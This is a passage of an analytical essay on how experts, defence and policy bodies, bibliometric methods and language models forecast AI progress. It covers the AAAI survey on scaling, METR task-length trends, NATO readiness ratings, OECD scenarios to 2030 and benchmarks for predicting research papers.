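The panel gave no dates, but events still overtook its assessment of language models. It judged that they showed no "deep understanding" of text, which was "fundamentally limiting their utility in many sensitive applications". ChatGPT appeared about a year later, and people soon used it for medical and legal questions. The panel may still be right that the models lack deep understanding, but it named no test for this, and any such lack has limited their use much less than its wording suggests.

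Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, chairs the 2026 panel, according to *Mike Wooldridge The AI 100*, a page from Stanford HAI, the university institute that runs the study. In spring 2026, AI100 still described the report as "coming soon" and gave its theme as the "scaling era". The questions stay the same, so readers will be able to compare the report's answers with those of 2016 and 2021 and see how expert opinion has changed. This is difficult with GESDA because its sub-fields change.

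### The AAAI panel and its survey

Francesca Rossi of IBM, AAAI's president at the time, chose 24 experienced researchers for the panel that produced AAAI (2025), *AAAI 2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*. They worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025, mainly through monthly calls, and met in person for one day. Gil and Selman were members, as were two of the 2019 workshop leaders, Thomas Dietterich and Kenneth Forbus.

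The report has 17 chapters. About half cover technical subjects, such as reasoning, factual accuracy, agents, robots and AGI. The rest cover topics such as ethics, sustainability, the role of universities and geopolitics. Each chapter sketches its topic's history, current trends and open challenges. The challenges are mostly questions, such as how far language models can replace symbolic reasoning. Unlike the 2019 workshops, the panel did not attach a series of dated milestones to them.

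The Computing Community Consortium's *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (2025) describes possible directions for the field. A task force wrote it after holding roundtables with AAAI fellows and other researchers in February and March 2025.

AAAI also surveyed its community and received 475 responses. About 20% of respondents were students. Most (67%) were affiliated mainly with universities, and 19% with companies. By region, 53% were from North America, 20% from Asia and 19% from Europe.

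Respondents chose which themes to answer questions on. Just over 55% chose reasoning, and 31% chose robots and other AI with a body. The percentages for AI agents, such as 68.86% and 54.49%, are consistent with a group of 167 people. Most results therefore come from far fewer than 475 researchers, and from those most interested in the theme.

Most respondents doubted that neural networks alone would be enough for human-level reasoning. AAAI asked what minimum percentage of symbolic techniques, meaning explicit rules and logic, such reasoning would require, and 61.8% answered half or more, including 24.8% who answered three-quarters or more. These answers are hard to interpret because AAAI's summary does not define what the percentage is a share of, which could be the program code, the computing time or the number of ideas. Around 60% of respondents also disagreed that researchers would soon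 solve the problem of AI systems stating falsehoods.

### What the vote on scaling means

In the most widely reported result, 76% of respondents told AAAI that scaling up current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. This is the closest thing to polling evidence for GESDA's "growing consensus" against relying on scaling.

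If the AGI questions drew between 150 and 260 people, as other themes did, the 76% represents about 110 to 200 researchers. Most were probably academics, who can't afford the largest experiments and whose own work matters more if the field needs new ideas. Company researchers have the opposite interest, because their employers have invested heavily in scaling. The vote is good evidence of opinion among university AI researchers, but weaker evidence of opinion among the people who train the largest models.

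The wording is ambiguous in three ways. It gives no date, so "unlikely" could mean unlikely by 2030 or unlikely ever. It does not define AGI, and experts disagree on the definition. The meaning of "current approaches" was also changing in early 2025, just after companies had begun to train "reasoning" models with large amounts of reinforcement learning. A respondent who considered this a new approach could vote "unlikely" and still expect AGI soon.

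The vote also did not measure how many respondents expected AGI by another route. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* reports that 77% would prioritize AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, while 23% preferred the direct pursuit of AGI. That question concerns what researchers should do, and people who agree on it can still disagree about what scaling will achieve.

### The case that scaling and reinforcement learning are enough

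In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program or a person scores each attempt, and training makes the steps in the high-scoring attempts more likely. The amount of human writing therefore no longer limits what a model can learn. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero had already shown this in Go, where it discovered its own tactics without any records of human games. Supporters of scaling argue that the same method works for programming, mathematics and any other task whose results a computer can check.

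The researchers' best evidence is the speed of recent progress. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long a skilled person would need. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) gives figures of about 30 seconds in 2022, 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, 6 hours in 2025 and 12 hours in 2026, which means the length doubled roughly every five months. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic and so has a stake in the subject, but the measurements are METR's.

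Results on other tests are similar. Models now beat human baselines on PhD-level science questions and competition mathematics, according to The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026). Their score on a widely used test of fixing bugs in real software rose from 60% to nearly 100%.

Sceptics have also been poor at identifying what would hold AI back. Gil and Selman thought that AI would need huge databases of facts, and GESDA's 2024 edition listed mathematics and logic as weak points. In both cases, larger models with more training made rapid progress without the proposed remedy. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, similarly argues in *Beyond the AI Hype* that new approaches are overcoming the apparent limits of scaling, though reliability is still a problem.

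Another argument is that scaling could lead to AGI indirectly. If larger models become good enough at AI research, they could find whatever idea is still missing. Scaling could then produce AGI even if the majority in the AAAI survey is right that AGI requires a new idea.

### The case that something is missing

The opposing view starts from abilities that current systems lack, which The Decoder lists as long-term planning, continual learning and a basic understanding of the real world. Continual learning is the clearest case. A person who joins a laboratory gets better at the job every week, but a model's weights normally stay the same after training. The model can keep notes and reread them, which helps, but nobody has shown that notes can replace what a person learns through practice.

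Reinforcement learning also requires a way to score results. A computer can check a proof or run a program, but it can't easily judge whether a research question is worth a year's work. If progress depends on such checks, METR's figures may not apply to work that lacks them, because the figures come from tasks with clear results. They also use a 50% success threshold. A model that completes 12-hour tasks half the time would complete two in a row only a quarter of the time, if its failures are independent.

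AAAI's panel wanted more research on combining language models with formal reasoning programs, such as those that engineers use to verify computer chips. These programs guarantee that their conclusions follow from the premises, whereas a language model's reasoning is "plausible", which means that it usually looks right and often is.

The mathematical results of 2026 partly support both sides. OpenAI's model was a neural network, which counts against the idea that at least half of a reasoning system must be symbolic. But nearly half of its papers came with proofs that a program could formally check. Here the symbolic part was essential for trusting the results but much less important for finding them. Many of the AAAI respondents probably expected symbolic methods to contribute more to finding results.

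### Whether AI can automate AI research

To find a missing idea by themselves, AI systems must be able to do research that no program can score. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) reports two case studies that tested this. Agents received the central question of an unpublished paper, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They did all the engineering without help, but the paper's authors rejected both results. The essay argues that most tests of AI research make automation look closer than it is because they cover narrow tasks with easily verified results.

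Other evidence suggests that AI already contributes to smaller advances. In a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, contestants have credited AI systems with helping on four recent improvements. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* lists only human work among the deep contributions, including a method called Muon that cut the training time by 21% in October 2024. The paper also reports that an AI system made a program used in AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, more than 15% faster than the best human versions.

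"Automating AI research" is therefore too broad to be a single milestone. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, by the research group Epoch AI, divides the work of an AI company into more than sixty tasks and rates from 0 to 5 how far current systems automate each one. Writing code and running experiments are much more automated than choosing an original idea. Google DeepMind has set thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, DeepMind's safety documentation for Gemini 4 Argon, a 2026 model, lists both as not reached.

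On this evidence, the AAAI majority was too pessimistic about what scaling would do for tasks with checkable answers. It may still be right about AGI, because AI systems have yet to show that they can come up with important new methods. The evidence on this point is thin, however, because the case studies covered only two papers and the contest only one small model.

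## NATO's technology trends to 2045 and the OECD's AI scenarios to 2030

Defence ministries have to commit money to technology long before they know how it will develop, because a warship ordered in 2026 may still be in service in 2060. NATO's Science and Technology Organization (STO), a network of several thousand scientists and engineers, therefore publishes assessments that look 20 years ahead. In its 2020 and 2023 reports, the STO gave ratings and dates for AI. In an OECD paper on AI up to 2030, Hobbs and colleagues instead describe four futures without ranking them by likelihood.

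### How NATO builds its assessments

In October 2019, NATO's defence ministers approved a list of seven technologies: data, AI, autonomy, space, hypersonic weapons, quantum technology and biotechnology. In *Science & Technology Trends 2020-2040*, Reding and Eaton (2020) assessed all seven and added new materials. They looked for technologies that were likely to become affordable within 20 years and would challenge NATO's forces and affect its planning.

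NATO's report draws partly on the STO's "technology watch cards", in which expert panels assess how mature a piece of research is and how it might affect NATO or its opponents. It also uses workshops, national research programmes and many forecasts by other organisations. Its use of those forecasts makes it weaker as independent evidence. If NATO's date for an AI advance matches a consultancy's, it may have come from the consultancy's report.

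*Science & Technology Trends 2023-2043* (Reding, Martín Blanco and colleagues, 2023) extended the list to ten technologies and added three sources. The first was software that searches millions of research papers and abstracts, and the second was an online exercise in which more than 200 people, in groups of 8 to 14, worked out how new technologies would affect four invented conflicts. The third was a survey of the STO's network of about 5,000 people. About 8% replied, and each rated only the technologies they knew, so the AI ratings come from at most about 400 people and probably far fewer. Most were defence researchers, not developers of the leading commercial models.

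### Impact, readiness and horizon

The NATO report splits each technology into a few "focus areas" and rates each area separately. The impact rating measures how much a technology would improve military performance, such as speed, range, accuracy or cost. An improvement of 10–50% counts as moderate, 50–100% as high, and more than 100% as revolutionary. A technology also counts as revolutionary if it makes possible a task people had thought impossible.

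The rating can depend on which measure is used. Suppose a program correctly identifies 60 of every 100 vehicles in satellite images. A moderate improvement would raise that to between 66 and 90, and a revolutionary one would require more than 120, which is impossible. But if the new version takes one second per image instead of one minute, the improvement in speed counts as revolutionary. Reding and Eaton call their own definition "somewhat subjective and imprecise".

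The readiness rating uses technology readiness levels, a scale from 1 to 9 that NASA developed. The table shows how a hypothetical AI translator for soldiers might move through the levels.

| Level | Meaning | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Researchers report the basic principles | A neural network learns to match sentences in two languages |
| 2 | Researchers propose a use | Engineers suggest a translator that soldiers can carry |
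| 3 | Experiments show that the critical function works | A program translates recorded speech |
| 4 | Components work in the laboratory | Speech recognition, translation and voice output work in a quiet room |
| 5 | Components work in a relevant environment | They also cope with engine noise and local dialects |
| 6 | A prototype works in a relevant environment | Soldiers use a handheld version in an exercise |
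| 7 | A prototype works in the real operating environment | A unit abroad tries the device on patrol |
| 8 | The finished system passes its tests | The army approves the device for service |
| 9 | The system has succeeded in real missions | Soldiers have relied on it in operations |

A technology can stall at any level, and Reding and colleagues note that most technologies fail. The horizon is the year they expect a technology to reach level 9, when it is fully mature.

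The scale suits rockets better than AI. A rocket engine stays the same after it passes its tests, but developers replace AI models every few months, and each new version may behave differently. A general-purpose model can also be at different levels for different tasks. Models have reached level 9 for drafting letters, but that is little evidence that they could safely advise a commander in battle.

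NATO's 2020 report also rated how much attention each area was attracting, on a scale from early excitement through disillusionment to routine use. The 2023 report dropped this rating because it added little information beyond the readiness level.

### What changed in the AI ratings

The table compares the impact, readiness level and horizon of each AI focus area in the two reports.

| Focus area | 2020 report | 2023 report |
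|---|---|---|
| Advanced algorithms, renamed "advanced AI" in 2023 | Revolutionary, level 4, 2030 | Revolutionary, levels 3–4, 2035 or later |
| Applications of AI | Revolutionary, level 6, 2030 | High, levels 5–6, 2025–2030 |
| Human-machine symbiosis (people and AI working as trusted partners) | High, level 4, 2035 | Revolutionary, levels 3–4, 2035 or later |
| Countering an opponent's AI and protecting one's own | No entry | Revolutionary, levels 3–4, 2030–2035 |

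NATO estimated in 2020 that advanced AI was ten years away, and in 2023 that it was at least 12 years away. It also rated the technology as slightly less ready in 2023. Technologies rarely become less ready, so the lower rating probably reflects the new method, which included a survey and gave ranges instead of single values. The survey closed at the beginning of November 2022, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the responses could not take it into account.

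Applications are now expected sooner but are no longer rated "revolutionary". This may be because people are less impressed by a technology once they can see it working. Similarly, GESDA gives generative AI a low score because the field is mature.

The date for advanced AI is almost impossible to check because Reding and colleagues use the term for methods that mature at different times. They include linear regression, a nineteenth-century statistical method, along with reinforcement learning and transformers. By 2026 transformers were in use worldwide, while AI that learns continually, as a person does, was still a research problem.

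Reding and Eaton also expected a slowdown that has not come. In their 2020 report for NATO, they saw early signs that AI research was reaching a plateau, and reported worries about another "AI winter", a period of slow growth and disappointment. Within months, OpenAI had shown with GPT-3 that a much larger language model could pick up new tasks from a few examples. In 2023 Reding and colleagues still thought an AI winter might come within five to ten years. They could still be right, since that period starts in 2028, but nothing in 2026 suggested that a winter was coming.

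The STO's treatment of AGI has also changed. In 2020 Reding and Eaton called it a difficult or "perhaps even chimeric" goal and thought it unlikely within 20 years. The 2023 report includes a short vignette, meant to stimulate discussion, in which general AI surpasses humanity. By 2025 the STO discussed what would follow "if" AGI were developed, without estimating how likely that was.

### The 2025 report

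NATO released the latest edition of its technology trends report on 9 April 2025. The public volume, the NATO Science & Technology Organization's *Science and Technology Macro Trends 2025–2045*, is written for senior leaders and describes six broad trends. One of them, "Race for AI and Quantum Superiority", covers both AI and quantum technology. A second, classified volume contains recommendations for future warfighting.

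The public volume does not rate AI's focus areas separately, so outsiders cannot continue the comparison beyond 2023. Instead, a chart shows how much impact the STO's experts expect from each of the six trends, on a scale from 0 to 10, and when they expect each trend to mature. It is not clear what maturity means here, since a race between countries has no point comparable to when soldiers can rely on a translator.

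The text on AI is mostly about competition. The STO reports that 60% of the top AI institutions are in the United States, but that from 2019 to 2023 China overtook the United States in highly cited papers in five research areas where it had trailed. The STO expects generative AI to change how researchers work, and warns that armed forces that rely too heavily on AI for decisions could escalate a conflict by accident. It also advises "like-minded nations" to pool expertise and resources to win the race, and members without a national quantum strategy to consider one.

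*A Critical View Of NATO's Science And Technology Trends 2025–2045*, an article in The Defence Horizon Journal, lists five weaknesses in the report, including an opaque method and technological determinism, the belief that technology drives events by itself. The criticism of the method is fair. The STO describes its method in a short list of sources, including surveys, AI tools and two workshops in 2024, and does not say how many experts answered. The charge of determinism is weaker, because the STO repeatedly points out that political rivalry also shapes which technologies governments develop.

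### The OECD's capability scale

The OECD's scenarios, published in February 2026, use the AI Capability Indicators, a scale that the organisation released in a trial version in 2025. It covers nine human abilities: language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, critical thinking about one's own reasoning, learning and memory, vision, handling objects, and robotic intelligence. AI gets a level from 1 to 5 for each, where level 1 covers problems that computers solved long ago and level 5 means that AI fully matches human ability. In the first assessment, AI was at level 2 or 3 in all nine.

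NATO's readiness levels measure how close a product is to use, whereas the OECD's levels measure what AI can do, whether or not anyone has turned it into a product. Rating the nine abilities separately shows how uneven AI is. A model could reach level 4 in language while robots stayed at level 2, a difference that a single date for AGI would hide. The weakness is that experts have to judge which level a system has reached, and may disagree when it can do something only most of the time.

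### The four scenarios and what separates them

The names of the scenarios describe the pace of progress up to 2030.

| Scenario | AI in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Progress stalls | AI is about as capable as in late 2025. It quickly does many tasks that take people hours, but still states falsehoods and fails unpredictably. |
| Progress slows | AI is a useful assistant for well-defined tasks that take people hours or days, and still needs a lot of guidance. |
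| Progress continues | AI does professional computer work that would take a person about a month, and works independently within set limits. |
| Progress accelerates | AI matches or exceeds people in most or all abilities and pursues broad goals by itself. |

Computing power, data, algorithms and investment determine which of these scenarios is closest to the truth. Suppose that each year developers use five times as much computing power and better algorithms triple what they get from each unit of it. After four years, effective computing power would be 15^4, or about 50,000, times greater. If investors stopped paying for more chips and only the algorithms improved, it would be 3^4, or 81, times greater. Prediction error falls steadily with each tenfold increase, and the first case brings nearly five such increases, compared with about two in the second.

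Progress could slow if developers run out of good text, though less so for tasks whose results a computer can check. Progress would accelerate most if AI systems became good enough at research to improve AI algorithms.

Hobbs and colleagues give no probabilities for their scenarios. They want to provide a baseline for studying how AI might affect economies and societies, and for that the scenarios only have to be plausible. Assigning probabilities would also require judging all four drivers at once, including whether investors will keep spending, which depends on interest rates and profits as well as technology.

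The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the four scenarios in its discussion of what AI may be able to do by 2030. They let its experts, who were writing for many governments, show how wide the range of possibilities is without agreeing on one path. A government can then ask whether its safety rules would work in each scenario.

The British government's *AI Scenarios 2030* groups five scenarios by whether progress slows, continues or takes off. The scenarios also vary in how widely people use AI, whether AI systems remain controllable, what happens to jobs and how well countries cooperate. The OECD's scenarios differ mainly in what AI can do, which makes them easier to compare with events. But they leave out much of what a labour or foreign ministry needs to know, since two countries with the same AI models could have very different levels of unemployment.

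### The Remote Labor Index and the events of 2026

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) tests whether AI agents can do paid freelance work, and it is the clearest single measure of progress since the OECD's starting point. It uses 240 real projects in fields such as game development, architecture, data analysis and video animation. The projects had taken professionals a median of about 11 hours and a mean of about 29 hours. Each agent gets the client's brief and files, and human judges decide whether its work is at least as good as the professional's.

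In October 2025 the best agent passed on 2.5% of the 240 projects. Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). Its table gives about 21% for both its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which is still more than eight times the best score of a year earlier.

These results have already made the "progress stalls" scenario outdated for 2030. AI could still stop improving in 2027, but at a much higher level than in late 2025. The "progress slows" scenario is also nearly outdated, because many of the index's projects are well-defined tasks that take people hours or days. It could still prove right if AI remains unreliable at such tasks, since even the best model fails on more than half of the projects.

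It is harder to tell whether progress is continuing or accelerating. The "progress continues" scenario requires AI to do a month's work, about 167 hours, while the average project in the index takes less than a fifth of that. METR's measurements of the length of tasks that models complete half the time offer a rough guide. If that length keeps doubling at its recent pace, it will grow from 12 hours to 167 in about 19 months, reaching a month's work by mid-2028 at the latest. That is sooner than the scenario requires, though few employers would leave an AI alone with a month's work if it succeeded only half the time.

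The index will not settle the question either. Its best score rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months, but it can rise only by a further factor of 2.4 before it reaches 100%. If the current pace continues, the index will stop measuring progress well before 2030.

The index also leaves out a lot of work, because Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that depend on discussions with the client, teamwork or physical tasks. Many jobs consist largely of finding out what a client or colleague wants, and a freelancer who is good at this may be worth hiring even if an AI produces better animations. The index also doesn't count the effort of checking the AI's work. A client who gives an AI 100 projects gets about 41 good results, but has to inspect all 100 to find them. The "progress accelerates" scenario covers abilities such as handling objects, on which the index provides no evidence.

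### What planners can do with a rating or a set of scenarios

Ratings help planners decide what to do first. From the 2023 table, NATO could conclude that it should buy AI applications in the late 2020s but keep funding research on human-machine symbiosis, which was at least 12 years from maturity. Because the same scale covers all ten technologies, NATO could compare AI with hypersonic weapons or new materials. According to Wilton Park, a British government forum for policy discussions, NATO has removed data from the list because it considers the field mature. NATO also took the 2025 trends into account in its latest science and technology strategy.

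The disadvantage is that a rating gives planners only one future. NATO's table does not show what they should do differently if advanced AI arrives in 2028 instead of 2035. The Radar's timelines for 5, 10 and 25 years have the same weakness.

Scenarios let a planner test a decision before making it. The British government's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* describes them as a way to find "a resilient course of action", meaning one that works reasonably well in many futures. For example, a hypothetical tax office must decide now how many case workers to employ in 2030. It expects to need 900 if AI progress stalls, 700 if it slows, 400 if it continues and 100 if it accelerates. Each surplus worker costs €50,000 a year, and each worker it lacks costs €100,000 a year in delays and uncollected tax. The table shows the yearly cost of getting the number wrong, in millions of euros.

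| Workers employed | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 0 | 10 | 25 | 40 | 40 |
| 600 | 30 | 10 | 10 | 25 | 30 |
| 400 | 50 | 30 | 0 | 15 | 50 |

Employing 600 people has the least expensive worst case, though it is not the single best choice in any scenario. An office that planned for only one scenario would probably not have considered it.

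Critics object that people given several scenarios without probabilities will pick the middle one. The OECD has four scenarios, so none is exactly in the middle, but "progress continues" sounds like the neutral choice. A manager who planned only for that scenario would employ 400 people and lose €50 million a year if progress stalled.

Defenders of scenarios reply that this is a misuse, since planners are meant to check a plan against all of them. They add that probabilities would give readers false confidence and distract them from unlikely futures that could do great harm. This is a good answer for a planner who wants to avoid the worst outcome, but it doesn't help one who has to decide how much to pay for that protection, because employing 600 people instead of 400 costs an extra €10 million a year if progress continues or accelerates.

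However, the tax office doesn't need an exact probability for each scenario. Compared with 400 workers, 600 saves €20 million if progress stalls or slows and costs €10 million more if it continues or accelerates. If p is the chance that progress stalls or slows, 600 is the better choice on average when:

20 × p > 10 × (1 − p), so p > 1/3

The office therefore only has to judge whether that chance is above or below one in three. Forecasters who give probabilities can help, and the events of 2026 suggest it is below.

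## Finding emerging AI topics by analysing research papers

GESDA, NISTEP and NATO rely mainly on expert opinion. Software can also look for emerging topics in research papers. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), which gives the Commission scientific advice, measures how fast new terms spread through the literature. Entrants to the Science4Cast competition predicted which AI concepts researchers would combine next. More recently, researchers have tested whether language models can predict future papers and their results.

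### How the Joint Research Centre finds weak signals

The Joint Research Centre published its first list of "weak signals", 256 early signs of new technologies, in 2019. It has used much the same method since, which Eulaerts, Joanny and colleagues (2022), in *Weak signals in Science and Technologies in 2021*, explain in the most detail:

1. Software extracts terms from the titles, abstracts and keywords of about 11 million recent publications in Scopus, a database of mainly peer-reviewed research. It merges different spellings of the same term, which left 7,884,935 terms for the 2021 edition.
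2. For each term, the software collects the publications since 1996 that use it and calculates the share that appeared in the last few years. The JRC calls this share "activeness".
3. The software drops terms with fewer than five publications. It also drops terms whose publications have little in common, such as papers that share only the name of a conference.
4. JRC staff remove misspelt words, refine the search for each remaining term, add patents and EU-funded projects, and reject old technologies that have merely acquired a new name. Specialists at the European Medicines Agency pick out the most relevant medical signals.
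5. The JRC groups the remaining signals by field, based on the journals in which the publications appeared.

The 2021 edition ended up with 93 signals, or one for about every 85,000 terms.

One of the 75 signals that Eulaerts, Joanny and colleagues (2021), in *Weak signals in Science and Technologies*, listed for 2020 was "text to image synthesis", in which a program produces a picture from a written description. Suppose researchers had published 500 papers on it since 1996, 450 of them in the last three years. Then:

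Activeness = 450 ÷ 500 = 90%

Part of such a score comes from the growth of AI research as a whole. Krenn, Buffoni and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting the Future of AI with AI*, found that the number of AI papers per month doubled about every 23 months. At that rate, an AI topic that grew only as fast as the field would have an activeness of about 66%, because 1 − 2^(−36/23) = 0.66. The formula does not correct for this, so it favours AI topics over topics in slower-growing fields.

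Human review matters because the software can't tell a technology from an event. In the 2020 edition, it found 106 signals connected with Covid-19, including the names of the Diamond Princess, a cruise ship, and George Floyd, whom a police officer murdered that year.

### What the signals caught and missed

The JRC was right about text-to-image synthesis. In 2022 several companies released image generators, and millions of people used them. But the JRC, following the literature of the time, expected progress to come especially from generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes images and a second tries to tell them from real ones. Most of the successful products used diffusion models, which start from random noise and turn it into a picture step by step. Counting papers had revealed the problem that researchers were trying to solve, but not the method that most of these products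 would use.

The JRC was late to identify large language models as an emerging topic. The 2024 edition of *Weak signals in Science and Technologies* (Eulaerts, Grabowska and Bergamini, 2025) lists them among its 25 signals in AI and machine learning, but ChatGPT had been available for more than two years when it was published, so the signal was no longer weak. The oldest document the JRC found on the topic dates from 1996, but 99.04% date from 2021 or later, a share the JRC calls "activeness". Researchers had built such models for several years before 2021, but few of the documents are that old, probably because the models usually went by other names.

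Some of the delay comes from the data, because the 2024 edition used publications up to 2023 and peer review adds months before publication. The list includes six varieties of federated learning, a way to train a model without collecting users' data in one place. It has no entry for AI agents or reasoning models, although companies were already selling both when the JRC published the list.

The 2021 edition might have identified language models earlier. The software detected many signals related to neural networks that year, but Eulaerts and colleagues set them aside, perhaps because the previous edition had already covered neural networks as a group. They published the report in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared.

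### Science4Cast and the network of AI concepts

Activeness shows which topics have already grown. In the Science4Cast competition, from August to November 2021, teams tried to predict which concepts AI researchers would study together for the first time. Krenn and colleagues, several of whom had entered, then compared ten methods on a wider set of tasks. Their study was published in a journal as *Forecasting the future of artificial intelligence with machine learning-based link prediction* (2023), but the figures here come from the 2022 version.

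The nodes in one network of AI research are 64,719 concepts extracted from the titles and abstracts of 143,000 AI papers written between 1992 and 2020. If an abstract mentions both "language model" and "theorem proving", those two nodes get a link marked with the paper's date. About 17.9 million of the 2.1 billion possible pairs are linked, so fewer than one pair in a hundred had appeared together in an abstract.

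Each method received 10 million unlinked pairs of concepts and ranked them by how likely researchers were to link them within one, three or five years. *Network-based link prediction of scientific concepts* (2022) explains that teams in the competition could train on the 2014 network and the links that had formed by 2017, and then had to predict new links from the 2017 network.

Krenn and colleagues scored the rankings by the area under the ROC curve (AUC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen pair that did become linked ranks above a randomly chosen pair that did not. An invented example has five pairs:

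| Pair | Predicted score | Linked three years later? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | Yes |
| B | 0.7 | No |
| C | 0.4 | Yes |
| D | 0.3 | No |
| E | 0.1 | No |

There are six ways to compare a linked pair with an unlinked one. Pair A ranks above B, D and E, and pair C ranks above D and E but below B. The ranking is right in five of the six comparisons, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

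The best methods reached an AUC of up to 0.93 for predicting a first link between two concepts, and above 0.99 for predicting which pairs would go from no papers to at least three. Krenn and colleagues checked for data errors that could explain the higher score, found none, and left the cause an open question. One likely reason is that a new pair gets three papers quickly only if both concepts are already very popular, which makes such pairs easy to identify.

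A method with a high AUC can still produce a poor shortlist, because only 1–3% of the pairs became linked. Suppose the share is 2%, or 200,000 of the 10 million pairs. A method with an AUC of about 0.9 might shortlist 80% of these, along with 15% of the pairs that never become linked. The shortlist would then have 160,000 correct pairs and 1.47 million wrong ones, so only about one in ten shortlisted pairs would be correct.

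### Why simple features did well

Krenn and colleagues were surprised that the best methods used features that people had designed by hand. Two of the simplest need no machine learning at all:

- Preferential attachment adds up the number of links that the two concepts already have. It favours pairs of popular concepts.
- Common neighbours counts the concepts that already have links to both. If "language model" and "theorem proving" each appear with "search" and "reasoning", researchers are more likely to bring them together.

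Both came close to the best methods on some tasks and beat some of the learning-based ones, using very little computing power. The strongest entries fed many such counts and their changes over time into a machine-learning model. A transformer that learned patterns directly from yearly snapshots of the network did worse.

Much of the predictability of AI research therefore comes from popularity, because popular concepts get combined with almost everything. But the ten most connected nodes include "experimental result", "real world" and "large scale", which are phrases from abstracts rather than research topics.

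The test also gave the methods information that a forecaster would lack. Krenn and colleagues compiled the list of concepts from all the papers up to 2020, so the 2014 network already contained nodes for terms that nobody had yet used and that a forecaster in 2014 would have had to think of.

Krenn and colleagues acknowledge that a predicted link may be unimportant, and that unexpected combinations of distant fields often have more impact than predictable ones. Krenn still hopes for a tool that suggests projects to individual scientists, "almost like an artificial muse", according to the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light's *Artificial intelligence predicts the future of artificial intelligence research*. If many scientists used such a tool, some of its predictions would come true because scientists had followed its suggestions.

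### Asking language models to predict papers

A link between two concepts describes very little of a paper, but language models can write a whole abstract. *PreScience* (Ajith, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested how well they predict real ones. It used 98,000 AI papers from October 2023 to September 2025, with the second year kept for testing. In the main task, a model reads the titles and abstracts of the earlier papers that most influenced a future paper, then predicts that paper's title and abstract. A second language model rates how closely the prediction matches the real abstract on a scale from 1 to 10. The second model's rankings agreed with those of experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other.

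| Text compared with the real abstract | Average score |
|---|---|
| A random paper from the same field | 1.27 |
| Prediction by OLMo 3 7B, a small open model trained for the task | 4.03 |
| One of the influential earlier papers, chosen at random | 4.31 |
| Prediction by GPT-4o | 4.71 |
| Prediction by Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.04 |
| Prediction by GPT-5 | 5.64 |
| Prediction by a GPT-5 agent that could search the earlier literature | 5.86 |
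| A paraphrase of the real abstract | 10.00 |

GPT-5 scored only 1.3 points more than a method that copies one of the earlier papers, though some of its predictions were very close. A September 2025 paper showed that a direction in a language model's internal activity indicates whether the model can answer a question from the text it has been given. The GPT-5 agent proposed nearly the same idea and scored 9 out of 10. But it was given a list of the paper's main influences, which a forecaster wouldn't have because the list exists only once the paper has been written.

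Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, removed that help. They gave models only a field's recent papers and had them propose five ideas, which a judge model compared with papers from roughly the following three months. They ran 624 tests, covering 52 topics and 12 starting dates. To count as a match, a paper had to address nearly the same problem with nearly the same method, and do so specifically enough. For one forecast, the judge accepted a paper that used a fixed set of tactics for getting round a chatbot's safety rules, but rejected another whose system discovered its own tactics.

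GPT-4.1 had at least one match in 49% of the tests when it worked directly from recent abstracts, and in 76% when it first condensed the recent papers into one paragraph. The much smaller Qwen2.5-7B did better, with 57% from the abstracts and 95% with the condensing step.

The small model probably doesn't understand research better. Li and colleagues found that its forecasts were broader, though they could not measure how much of its lead this explained. Breadth helps a lot when there are many papers to match. The average test had 313 papers, and if the chances are independent, an idea with a 1% chance of fitting any one paper has a 96% chance of fitting at least one of them. GESDA's vaguest projections are likely to match some future development for the same reason.

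Other projects make narrower predictions, which are easier to score. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) presents models that choose the more successful of two ideas, based on results from public leaderboards. Small models trained for this task matched or beat leading models, but the data covered only language processing. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tested whether models can predict the outcome of an AI experiment without running it.

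### Keeping the answers out of the training data

A language model may have been trained on the papers it is supposed to predict. This problem, called leakage, would make recall look like forecasting ability. Li and colleagues point out that giving the model only old papers as input does not solve it, because the newer ones may already be in its training data.

To guard against leakage, Ajith and colleagues used test papers published after the training data of GPT-5 and GPT-4o ended, and marked the models for which this was not true. One of the marked models, GPT-5.2, scored 5.60, slightly less than GPT-5, so leakage probably helped little. *Bridging AI and Science* (2024), which concerns links between AI methods and scientific problems, included an older model whose knowledge ended in September 2021 and tested it on 1,225 papers from 2023 and 2024.

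The strictest remedy is to predict results as they come out. For *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025), researchers collected 79 new results from 52 papers and had GPT-5 predict the scores before search engines had indexed the papers. Its predictions were off by 14.1 points on average, with a correlation of 0.78 between predicted and actual scores. That is accurate enough to tell easy tests from hard ones, but the average error is often larger than the gap between successive generations of models.

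All three remedies make it hard to test the best models' predictions about anything but the near future. The leading models of December 2026 were probably trained on most of the papers in Ajith and colleagues' test set, so a fair test would have to use papers from the last few months. These models might well score higher than GPT-5.

### Whether data avoids experts' biases

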